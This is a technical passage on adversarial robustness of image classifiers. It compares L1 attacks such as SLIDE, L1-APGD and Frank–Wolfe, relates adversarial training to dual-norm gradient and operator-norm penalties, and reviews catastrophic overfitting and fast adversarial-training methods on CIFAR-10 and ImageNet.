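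Croce and Hein tested this version on 12 CIFAR-10 models, with ε = 12 and 100 steps. They varied the share of coordinates in SLIDE from 0.1% to 10%. The table gives the remaining accuracy in per cent for five of the models. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Model | SLIDE, 3 coordinates | SLIDE, 9 | SLIDE, 31 | SLIDE, 92 | SLIDE, 307 | L1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against L1 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 65.7 | 61.3 |
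| Trained against all three norms | 63.6 | 58.5 | 53.2 | 51.7 | 62.2 | 49.7 |
| Trained against L2 | 49.6 | 40.0 | 35.1 | 47.4 | 67.4 | 30.2 |
| Trained against L-infinity | 34.0 | 23.6 | 14.2 | 17.0 | 59.4 | 8.0 |
| Defence with masked gradients | 28.2 | 30.1 | 33.3 | 36.1 | 45.4 | 41.4 |

On the first four models, SLIDE was weaker when its steps changed too few or too many coordinates, and the best number depended on the model. Without any tuning, L1-APGD beat the best of the five SLIDE settings on 11 of the 12 models. The exception was the defence with masked gradients. The Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, reduced that model's accuracy to 20.2%.

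The extra work adds little time. For 1,000 images on one network, SLIDE took about 25 seconds and L1-APGD took 27. Ten restarts hardly helped SLIDE, lowering the L1-trained model's accuracy under attack only from 66.6% to 65.9%. With ten restarts, the Brendel & Bethge attack reduced that model's accuracy to 59.9%, slightly below the 60.3% for AutoAttack's L1 version, which includes L1-APGD. But a single run took 149 seconds, and on ImageNet the attack was about 14 times slower than L1-APGD.

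Weak L1 attacks made some defences look far more robust than they were. One CIFAR-10 model had a reported accuracy of 59.6% under L1 attack, but AutoAttack reduced it to 7.6%.

Fixing the number of coordinates causes a different problem in adversarial training. When Croce and Hein trained a model on ten-step SLIDE with the default 1% of coordinates, the model suddenly lost nearly all its robustness to L1-APGD but stayed robust to SLIDE. This resembles the catastrophic overfitting that occurs with FGSM, although SLIDE takes ten steps rather than one. Raising the share to 5% prevented the collapse, but final robustness was only about 50%. Training on ten-step L1-APGD gave 59.7% robustness under the strongest combination of attacks.

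Tramèr and Boneh had already seen a model overfit to a fixed share. They avoided this by drawing the share at random between 0.5% and 20% and using 20 steps. Croce and Hein suspect that standard L1 attacks always produce perturbations of similar sparsity, so the model never learns to resist sparser or denser ones, but they have not tested this explanation separately.

### Frank–Wolfe against PGD under an L1 limit

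The Frank–Wolfe method uses the one-coordinate solution directly, so it keeps L1 perturbations extremely sparse. Korotkova and Katrutsa compared it with PGD on several models. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 after ten steps of each attack. The model's accuracy on clean images was 94.37%.

| Attack | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 | ε = 64/255 | Coordinates changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
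| Frank–Wolfe | 94.00% | 93.62% | 93.09% | 92.08% | 2.8 |
| PGD | 94.24% | 94.23% | 94.19% | 94.19% | 2,957 |

Frank–Wolfe does better at every budget, but both attacks do little harm because the budgets are tiny. The largest, 64/255, is about 0.25, or 2% of the usual 12. A single colour value can often change by that much without leaving its allowed range, so pixel limits hardly matter and the one-coordinate solution is close to optimal. The result is therefore weak evidence about attacks at ε = 12.

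The PGD baseline also looks weak. Increasing its budget eightfold lowered accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, and PGD changed nearly all 3,072 coordinates. Steps that were too short to use the budget, or that spread it almost evenly over the image, would explain this, but Korotkova and Katrutsa do not give the step size. On the MNIST linear classifier, one Frank–Wolfe step with ε = 0.5 reduced accuracy from 92.68% to 87.22%, while one PGD step left it at 92.64%.

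They also report that Frank–Wolfe was about 100 times faster than PGD on the ResNet. PGD's projection adds little work, so most of the difference probably comes from the implementation. On a vision transformer, five steps took 1.94 seconds with Frank–Wolfe and 2.09 seconds with PGD.

The tables include FGSM for reference, but FGSM has an L-infinity limit, while Frank–Wolfe has an L1 limit with the same numerical value. At 8/255, FGSM may change every coordinate by that amount, for a total L1 change of up to 96, whereas Frank–Wolfe's changes may add up to only 0.03 across the whole image. The much lower accuracy under FGSM therefore does not show that it is the better method.

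The table's ten-step Frank–Wolfe row for the transformer is almost certainly a copying error. It has the same four accuracies and 2.78 changed coordinates as the ResNet's row. It also gives an accuracy of 92.08% at the largest budget, although five steps left 97.21% and the clean accuracy was 97.28%. Without that row, no L1 attack in the table lowered the transformer's accuracy by more than 0.07 percentage points, which is too little to rank the methods.

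Tramèr and Boneh found that SLIDE reached a much higher loss than an earlier L1 Frank–Wolfe attack. They blamed the Frank–Wolfe attack's step sizes, which shrink in proportion to 1/k after k steps. The early steps therefore have the most influence, and on a loss with many peaks they can lead the attack to a low peak.

The two findings are compatible because SLIDE is a much stronger attack than the later study's PGD baseline, and Tramèr and Boneh's main L1 budgets were far larger, at 10 for MNIST and about 7.8 for CIFAR-10. At such budgets, an attacker could improve Frank–Wolfe by replacing the one-coordinate solution with the exact maximiser for images, which changes around 2ε coordinates per step. Neither comparison tests that version.

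### How much L1 attacks need large changes

The linear solution makes large changes to a few coordinates, whether one or 25. In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues asked whether successful L1 attacks need changes that large. They kept the L1 budget but added a cap c on the change to any single coordinate. In the exact linear solution, the cap replaces the room zᵢ with the smaller of zᵢ and c. With a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, an attacker must change at least 64 coordinates to use the whole budget.

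They applied the cap to L1-APGD, SLIDE and the L1 version of the fast minimum-norm attack by changing only the projection. They attacked six ordinary models, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for 18 combinations of attack and model. The main L1 budgets were 4 for the CIFAR models and 20 for the ImageNet models. For each combination, they tested six caps between 2/255 and 64/255 and looked for the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

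In all 18 cases, a cap of 32/255 or less was enough. The median attack kept 97% of its success, while its largest change to any coordinate fell by 80%. The effective number of changed coordinates, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled. (This number equals k if k coordinates change equally.) On an ImageNet ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 reduced L1-APGD's success only from 89.0% to 85.0%.

The 97% is partly due to the selection rule, which excluded any cap that kept less than 95%. The more informative result is how small the caps could be. The comparison also depends on how strong the uncapped attacks were. On an ImageNet transformer, L1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some that would have succeeded.

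Repeated runs narrowed such gaps. When Shirian and colleagues took the best of five runs on 700 images with the ResNet-50, L1-APGD's success rose from 88.7% to 92.4% without a cap and from 92.7% to 94.4% with a cap of 64/255. SLIDE had another advantage under the cap, because its capped version used the exact projection and its uncapped version used the original one. Some of the retained success therefore comes from better optimisation under the cap.

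Linear theory suggests why a cap weakens the attack so little. For a Gaussian gradient on a CIFAR-10 image with uniform colour values, filling coordinates in order of gradient magnitude with a budget of 4 gains about 13. A cap of 16/255 spreads the budget over more than 60 coordinates instead of about nine and lowers the gain by about a fifth, to about 10.6. The drop is small because the 60th-largest gradient magnitude is not much smaller than the ninth-largest. The uncapped attacks also succeeded on 89% to 97% of the CIFAR images, and many of these probably did not need the full budget.

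The attack has to account for the cap while it searches. In a control experiment on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, Shirian and colleagues compared searching under the cap with running an uncapped attack and clipping the result.

| Attack | Success after clipping the result | Success when searching under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| Fast minimum-norm attack | 3.8% | 91.9% |

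Clipping discards part of the perturbation without using the freed budget on other pixels. This is especially harmful to the minimum-norm attack, which searches for perturbations that only just cross the decision boundary, so losing even a small part can move the image back across it.

A second control tested whether the capped perturbations merely used less of the budget. For each successful capped attack by L1-APGD, the control was an uncapped attack on the same image with the same total change. On the CIFAR-10 model, the uncapped perturbations also succeeded on 99.3% of these images, but their median largest change was 0.306, compared with 0.063 under the cap. The same image can therefore have both a concentrated and a spread-out adversarial perturbation of equal L1 norm. This suggests that on ordinary models, large changes to single coordinates mostly result from how the attacks work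 and are seldom necessary for success.

Adversarially trained models gave less uniform results. The next table shows the tightest cap that kept 95% of each attack's success, again with budgets of 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet.

| Model | Trained against | L1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | L1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | all three norms | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | no cap possible | 64/255 |
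| Transformer, ImageNet | L-infinity | no cap possible | 4/255 |

Against the two transformers, L1-APGD fell below 95% of its original success under every cap tested. This makes sense because L-infinity training increases a model's resistance to small changes to all coordinates at once, and an L1 attacker can get around that by making a few large changes. SLIDE's cap of 4/255 on the ImageNet transformer is weak evidence to the contrary, because without a cap SLIDE succeeded on only 6.0% of the images, compared with 20.8% for L1-APGD.

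## Training against the perturbation: the dual norm as a penalty

Adversarial training makes the attacker's problem part of the training objective. Instead of lowering the average loss on the original images, it lowers the average of

the largest L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

For a linear model, this maximum has a closed form that contains the dual norm of the weights. For a neural network, using the dual norm of the input gradient instead gives only a first-order approximation, and training can lower that approximation without lowering the true maximum.

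### Logistic regression and weight decay

For binary logistic regression with labels of +1 and −1, the exact worst-case loss under an Lp limit is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖_q − y(w·x + b))).

Goodfellow and colleagues print a version with an extra factor of y, which turns the penalty into a reward when y = −1. Training would then favour large weights on every example of that class.

Weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, adds λ‖w‖ to the loss for some constant λ. The adversarial penalty sits inside the logarithm instead, which changes how strongly it acts. A small increase in ‖w‖_q raises the worst-case loss by ε times

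1/(1 + exp(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖_q)),

which is the probability the model gives to the wrong class on the perturbed input. Suppose ε‖w‖_q = 2. If y(w·x + b) is also 2, this factor is 0.5. If it is 10, the factor is 0.0003, and the penalty has almost vanished for that example. Weight decay has the same strength however well the model classifies the data.

If every training example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary and further than ε from it in the Lp norm, y(w·x + b) exceeds ε‖w‖_q for all of them. Multiplying w and b by 10 then lowers the worst-case loss, even though it also makes the penalty ten times as large. Adversarial training therefore constrains the direction of the weights but not necessarily their size. If the model fits the data poorly, the penalty stays active and makes the fit worse.

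Goodfellow and colleagues argue that with more than two classes, weight decay also overestimates the damage a perturbation can do. It penalises each class's weights as if each class could be attacked with a separate perturbation, but one perturbation usually cannot align with all of them. They expected the overestimate to be larger still in deep networks. On MNIST they got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, whereas L1 weight decay on the first layer, with a coefficient of only 0.0025, left the network stuck with an error above 5% on its training set. Smaller coefficients let it train but brought no benefit.

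The ε of 0.25 and the decay coefficient of 0.0025 can't be compared directly, because ε limits changes to pixels while the coefficient multiplies a sum over all first-layer weights. The test results are more informative. Adversarial training, with half the weight on clean images, lowered the error on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs.

### An exact penalty in linear regression

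In linear regression, the penalty never switches off. Let e = y − w·x be the prediction error on one example. A perturbation changes it to e − w·δ, so the largest absolute error is

|e| + ε‖w‖_q.

With w = (4, −2, 1, 0) and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, an attacker can increase the absolute error on every example by 0.7, whether that error starts at 0 or 100. Training on the worst-case absolute error is therefore the same as ordinary training plus a weight penalty. For an example with error e, the worst-case squared error is (|e| + ε‖w‖_q)², so the penalty is stronger on examples with larger errors.

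A similar result holds when one budget covers the whole dataset. Put the examples into the rows of a matrix X, so that the vector of errors is e = y − Xw, and let the attacker add a matrix Δ to X. Suppose the limit on Δ is that ‖Δu‖₂ ≤ λ‖u‖_q for every vector u. Then

‖e − Δw‖₂ ≤ ‖e‖₂ + ‖Δw‖₂ ≤ ‖e‖₂ + λ‖w‖_q.

The attacker can reach this bound if e is not zero. Let v be the linear maximiser for w with a budget of 1, and let row i of Δ be −λ(eᵢ/‖e‖₂)v. Then −Δw points along e and has length λ‖w‖_q. By Hölder's inequality, ‖Δu‖₂ = λ|v·u| ≤ λ‖u‖_q, so Δ is within the limit. The examples with the largest errors get the largest perturbations. Roth and colleagues start from this known equivalence between robust optimisation and regularisation in their work on deep networks.

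### Penalising the input gradient of a network

For a neural network, replacing the loss by its linear approximation gives

largest loss ≈ L(x, y) + ε‖g‖_q.

To first order, training on Lp perturbations is equivalent to adding ε times the Lq norm of the input gradient to the loss. The penalty uses the gradient's L1 norm for L-infinity perturbations, its L2 norm for L2 perturbations, and its largest absolute coordinate for L1 perturbations.

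If half the training loss comes from clean images, as in the MNIST experiments above, the penalty's weight falls to ε/2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive this version and point out that the L2 case is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to help networks generalise.

Training with the penalty and training on the attack also change the network's parameters θ in the same way, to first order in ε. Let v be the linear maximiser with a budget of 1, so that ‖g‖_q = g·v. A small change in θ also changes v, but the change in v has no first-order effect on g·v because v already maximises it. The derivative of the penalty is therefore ε times the derivative of g·v with v held fixed. Training on x + εv with v held fixed gives the same term when expanded in ε. This partly answers a concern of Goodfellow and colleagues, who noted that the sign function has no useful derivative,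 so training cannot account for how the attack changes with θ. Training does not need to account for this while the linear approximation holds. The equivalence also means that FGSM training avoids the second derivatives that an explicit gradient penalty requires.

To test the equivalence, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, some with gradient penalties and others on adversarial examples. When the penalty and attack strengths matched, the two methods gave almost the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability. Training on seven-step PGD gave similar results. The test attack changed each colour value by at most 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255, so the agreement supports the first-order argument mainly for small budgets.

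L1 and L2 gradient penalties also behaved alike once their strengths were matched. The two norms of the gradient were almost proportional across the trained networks, so lowering one lowered the other. One would expect this if the gradient's coordinates behave like independent random draws of equal variance.

### Operator norms

The input gradient describes how one number, the loss, responds to the input. Roth and colleagues instead consider all the class scores at once. Let f(x) be the vector of scores and J its Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of the individual scores. The operator norm of J is

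‖J‖_(p,r) = the largest ‖Jv‖_r over all v with ‖v‖_p = 1.

The induced norm of the Jacobian J measures how far a small input change can move the scores, using the Lp norm for the input change and the Lr norm for the score change. If r = ∞, it is the largest dual norm of any row of J. If p = r = 2, it is the largest singular value of J.

Suppose the attacker maximises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_r, and the whole ball lies inside one linear region of a ReLU network. The change in scores is then exactly Jδ, and its largest norm is ε‖J‖_(p,r). Each round of the attack has two parts:

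1. A forward pass computes Jv for the current direction v. The attack then finds the direction u in which the norm of the scores grows fastest.
2. A backward pass computes Jᵀu, the input gradient for that direction. The linear maximiser for Jᵀu becomes the new v.

Roth and colleagues prove that PGD follows exactly these steps when p and r are each 1, 2 or ∞ and its step length goes to infinity, so that each step discards the previous perturbation. For p = r = 2, these steps are the power method, a standard way to compute the largest singular value. Adversarial training with this attack is then the same procedure as training with a penalty on the operator norm. The theorem equates two algorithms but does not guarantee that either finds the true maximum. For some pairs of norms, such as p = ∞ with r = 2, computing the operator norm is NP-hard.

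A small example shows why one pass may not be enough. Suppose the first score changes at a rate of 3 with the first input coordinate, the second score changes at a rate of 1 with the second coordinate, and neither score depends on the other coordinate. An attacker who wants to raise the first score relative to the second moves along (3, −1). A unit step in this direction produces a score change of length 2.86. Another pass gives the direction (27, −1) and a length of 2.998, close to the maximum of 3. Roth and colleagues use this effect to explain why training on single-step attacks often fails to protect against multi-step ones. Their argument applies to attacks that maximize the size of the score change. For cross-entropy with a very small budget, the loss gradient already gives the best direction.

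On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues set the penalties so that all the models they compared were equally accurate on clean images. Operator-norm penalties and adversarial training made networks about equally robust at every perturbation size tested, and both made the scores more nearly linear around the images. A penalty on each layer's weight matrix, which takes less computation and does not depend on the images, hardly improved robustness. The operator-norm penalty takes as much computation as PGD training, so it is mainly useful for explaining what adversarial training does.

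### Why robustness in one norm may not carry over

A penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient can leave a network relying on a few coordinates, which is what an L1 attacker needs. A penalty on the largest coordinate can leave it relying on many weak ones, which is what an L-infinity attacker needs. Tramèr and Boneh use a simple distribution, from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, in which these two dangers exclude each other:

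- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- One strong coordinate, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise, where p₀ is at least 0.5.
- Each of d weak coordinates, x₁ to x_d, is an independent normal draw with variance 1 and mean yη, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α.

Take p₀ = 0.95, α = 2 and d = 10,000, so that η = 0.02. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₀ is right 95% of the time. One that uses the sign of the sum of the weak coordinates is right 97.7% of the time, because that sum has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100.

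With an L-infinity budget of 2η = 0.04, the attacker can shift every weak coordinate by 0.04, which moves their sum by 400 and reduces the second classifier's accuracy to 2.3%. The first classifier's accuracy stays at 95%. With an L1 budget of 2, the attacker can reverse x₀ and reduce the first classifier's accuracy to zero. The same budget can move the sum of the weak coordinates by only 2, which leaves the second classifier's accuracy at 97.6%.

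No classifier can avoid this conflict, however it combines the coordinates. An L-infinity attack can add −2yη to every weak coordinate, and an L1 attack can replace x₀ by −x₀. On examples with label +1, the L-infinity attack leaves the strong coordinate with the distribution for +1 but gives the weak ones the distribution for −1. The L1 attack produces the same distribution from examples with label −1. A classifier that answers +1 on a share a of these inputs is therefore right with probability a under the L-infinity attack and 1 − a under the L1 attack. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the classifier's accuracies under the two attacks add up to 1. Stronger attacks can only lower this total, so average accuracy cannot exceed 50%, which a classifier that always answers +1 also achieves.

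The proof depends on both the distribution and the budgets. With an L1 budget below 1, the attacker could not change the sign of x₀, and the first classifier would resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh stress that such distributions are much simpler than real data and do not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the conflict was much milder. The limits were 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1. The last column counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks.

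| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity attack | L1 attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Stronger of the two for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Without any conflict, one model could have reached at most 66.2% under both attacks, the lower of the two specialists' results. The combined model fell about five points short. It reached 100% accuracy on its training images, so the shortfall appeared only on new images, and more data or better generalisation might reduce it.

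The gap was larger on MNIST, where a model trained against all three norms resisted all of them on only 52.4% of digits. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of this to gradient masking. Their L-infinity model had learned to filter out pixel values below about 0.3, its training budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the gradient gives an L1 attacker almost no information about which ones to brighten past that threshold. The model kept 66.9% accuracy under the gradient-based SLIDE attack but 15.0% under the gradient-free pointwise attack. The models trained on all three norms also learned to filter out low pixel values.

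These findings do not contradict the close match between L1 and L2 gradient penalties. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured vulnerability mainly with a small L-infinity attack, while the conflict here is between L-infinity and L1 at much larger budgets.

An attacker might also mix the norms, using a share t of the L-infinity budget and 1 − t of the L1 budget. This doesn't help against a linear classifier. If the best pure L-infinity and L1 attacks lower the score by A and B, the mixture lowers it by at most tA + (1 − t)B, which is never more than the larger of A and B. On the CIFAR-10 model trained against both norms, mixed attacks lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

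### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on multi-step attacks is slow because every training step needs several extra forward and backward passes through the network. FGSM training needs only one, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, where accuracy under multi-step attacks collapses within a short period of training while accuracy under FGSM stays high.

FGSM training lowers L(x + ε sign(g), y), the loss at a single corner of the ball. The first-order argument replaces this with L(x, y) + ε‖g‖₁, which is correct only if the loss is linear all the way to that corner. Training can therefore lower the corner loss by making g smaller, as intended, or by curving the loss so that it rises and then falls again before the corner. The curved loss in the earlier sections rises inside the ball but is no higher at the FGSM corner than at x, so FGSM training would not penalize that rise.

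Measurements of the gradient fit this account. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks. Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, robustness to 50-step PGD collapsed as the norm of the input gradient rose, though a working gradient penalty should have kept the norm low. Under an L2 limit of 32/255, robustness did not collapse and the norm did not rise.

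These two runs differed in step length as well as in norm. An L2 budget of 32/255 is about 0.125, a quarter of the customary 0.5, whereas an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 norm of 1.74. The L-infinity steps were up to 14 times as long in L2 norm, and the curvature bound on the linear approximation's error grows with the square of that length. The short steps may have contributed as much as their direction to the L2 run's stability.

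### Choosing p to suit the gradient

Mehouachi and Jabari suspect that collapse occurs when a concentrated gradient meets an L-infinity limit. They measure concentration by

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)²,

adapted from the participation ratio, which physicists use to describe how widely an electron spreads over a material. The same formula gave the effective number of changed coordinates in the experiments with capped L1 attacks. For g = (4, −2, 1, 0), PR₁ is 49/21 ≈ 2.3. If no coordinate is zero, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is √(PR₁/d), so a concentrated gradient points far away from the FGSM step.

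PR₁ fell sharply when robustness collapsed. The timing supports a link between gradient concentration and the collapse, but it does not show that concentration came first, since the gradients may become concentrated because the network's loss has become more curved.

Replacing the L-infinity limit with an Lp limit for finite p brings the step closer to the gradient's direction but, if ε stays the same, also makes it smaller. If all coordinates of a CIFAR-10 gradient have equal magnitude, each coordinate changes by only 61% of ε at p = 16. In Mehouachi and Jabari's tests, no fixed p suited every dataset. Training was stable at values such as p = 2 and 4, but accuracy under PGD was only 20% to 40%. CIFAR-10 training collapsed somewhere above p = 16 to 32, and CIFAR-100 training collapsed at p = 16.

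Their solution chooses p for each image at each training step. It aims to reduce the angle θ between the training step and the gradient by a small fraction β, usually between 1% and 10%. For q close to 1, the cosine of this angle is approximately

√(PR₁/d) × (1 + (q − 1)ΔH).

The entropy gap ΔH measures how unevenly the gradient is spread. If ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁ is coordinate i's share of the total, ΔH is the average of −log ρᵢ over all coordinates minus the average weighted by ρᵢ. Setting the approximate cosine equal to τ = cos((1 − β)θ) and solving for q gives

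q = 1 + (τ√(d/PR₁) − 1)/ΔH, with p = q/(q − 1).

For a large Gaussian gradient, ΔH is log 2 ≈ 0.69, and p is about 73 for β = 0.02 and 16 for β = 0.1. For the more concentrated Laplace gradient, p is about 65 and 14. The method therefore stays fairly close to FGSM, and it needs only a few sums over the gradient, which FGSM already computes.

The next table gives the accuracies Mehouachi and Jabari report on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The competing methods also train with a single attack step. RS-FGSM starts that step from a random point in the ball, N-FGSM adds stronger noise and does not clip the result to the ball, and GradAlign adds a penalty to keep the gradient's direction stable.

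| Training method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive p | 69.6% | 51.3% | 41.1% | 37.2% |
| RS-FGSM | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 69.1% | 49.5% | 36.8% | 25.1% |
| GradAlign | 69.8% | 50.1% | 35.2% | 26.2% |

Adaptive p has its clearest advantage at large budgets, but the advantage shrinks under the stronger AutoAttack. At 16/255, the adaptive method's accuracy drops to 25.9%, compared with 22.5% for N-FGSM. The PGD and AutoAttack results also appear to come from different training runs. At 8/255, RS-FGSM has 0% accuracy under PGD but 35.8% under AutoAttack, which would be very unlikely if both results came from the same models.

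On ImageNet, ordinary FGSM training at 6/255 left a ResNet-50 with 48.6% accuracy on clean images and 0.08% under PGD. The adaptive method reached 19.8% under PGD, and N-FGSM reached 17.1%.

Mehouachi and Jabari also ran their method in the FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao published in 2026 to compare fast training methods on the same network and schedule. Their method ranks less favourably there. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and training time relative to FGSM on CIFAR-10.

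| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive p | 46.8% | 24.3% | 1.02 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 2.81 |
| Adaptive p, noisy start and consistency term | 49.6% | 26.4% | 1.42 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 3.52 |

Adaptive p alone improves greatly on FGSM with almost no extra computation, but N-FGSM and GradAlign both do slightly better. On CIFAR-100, it also collapsed late in training, and its reported score comes from an earlier checkpoint chosen by validation accuracy. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for that dataset.

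The stronger version starts from a noisy image and adds a consistency term, which penalises differences between the scores before and after the attack. When an ordinary FGSM step replaced the adaptive one, this version collapsed in one of three runs but averaged 49.3% in the other two. Choosing p therefore mainly made training more reliable and added little to robustness when training succeeded.

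### Straightening the loss or bounding it

Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced GradAlign in 2020 to make the first-order argument true. It trains the network so that the gradient at x points in nearly the same direction as the gradient at a random point nearby. If the direction is the same throughout the ball, a single step gives the best perturbation, even if the gradient's length changes. GradAlign takes a lot of computation because training has to differentiate the input gradients.

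You and Lee replace the training loss by an upper bound. For scores f(x), the loss at a perturbed input is at most

L(f(x)) + (f(x + δ) − f(x))·∇L + ¼‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂²,

where ∇L is the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores at the clean image. This follows from Taylor's theorem and the limit of 1/2 on the cross-entropy's curvature. ∇L is simply the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted for the correct class, so the bound needs no second derivatives of the network.

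For a small FGSM step, the middle term is approximately g·δ = ε‖g‖₁, which is the gradient penalty again. The last term penalises large changes in the scores. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 90%, and an attack lowers that class's score by 2 and raises the other's by 2. The clean loss is 0.11, the middle term is 0.4 and the last term is 2. The bound is therefore 2.51, compared with a true loss of 1.96 after the attack. Without the last term, the sum would be only 0.51.

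The bound applies to the perturbation the attack found, not the worst one in the ball, so it cannot compensate for a poor attack. Results from You and Lee for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show both the benefit and this limit. Each cell gives the result without the bound, then with it applied throughout training.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.3% → 71.1% | 43.3% → 38.5% | 0.86 → 1.16 |
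| N-FGSM | 81.2% → 80.8% | 45.2% → 47.0% | 0.58 → 0.70 |
| GradAlign | 82.9% → 79.8% | 45.8% → 47.3% | 3.02 → 3.27 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.5% → 80.2% | 48.3% → 49.9% | 2.34 → 2.64 |

N-FGSM with the bound is more robust than GradAlign without it and trains in less than a quarter of the time. GradAlign with the bound is only 0.3 percentage points more robust than N-FGSM with the bound. RS-FGSM gets worse with the bound, which You and Lee attribute to its poor adversarial examples, since the bound then smooths the loss around perturbations that aren't damaging.

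Because the bound overstates the true loss, it can also push a model too far towards robustness and lower its clean accuracy. You and Lee therefore tried gradually returning to the ordinary adversarial loss during training. For GradAlign, this raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.8% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.3% to 46.7%. They also found that, on 1,000 test images, the loss's largest curvature with respect to the input was generally lower in models trained with the bound.
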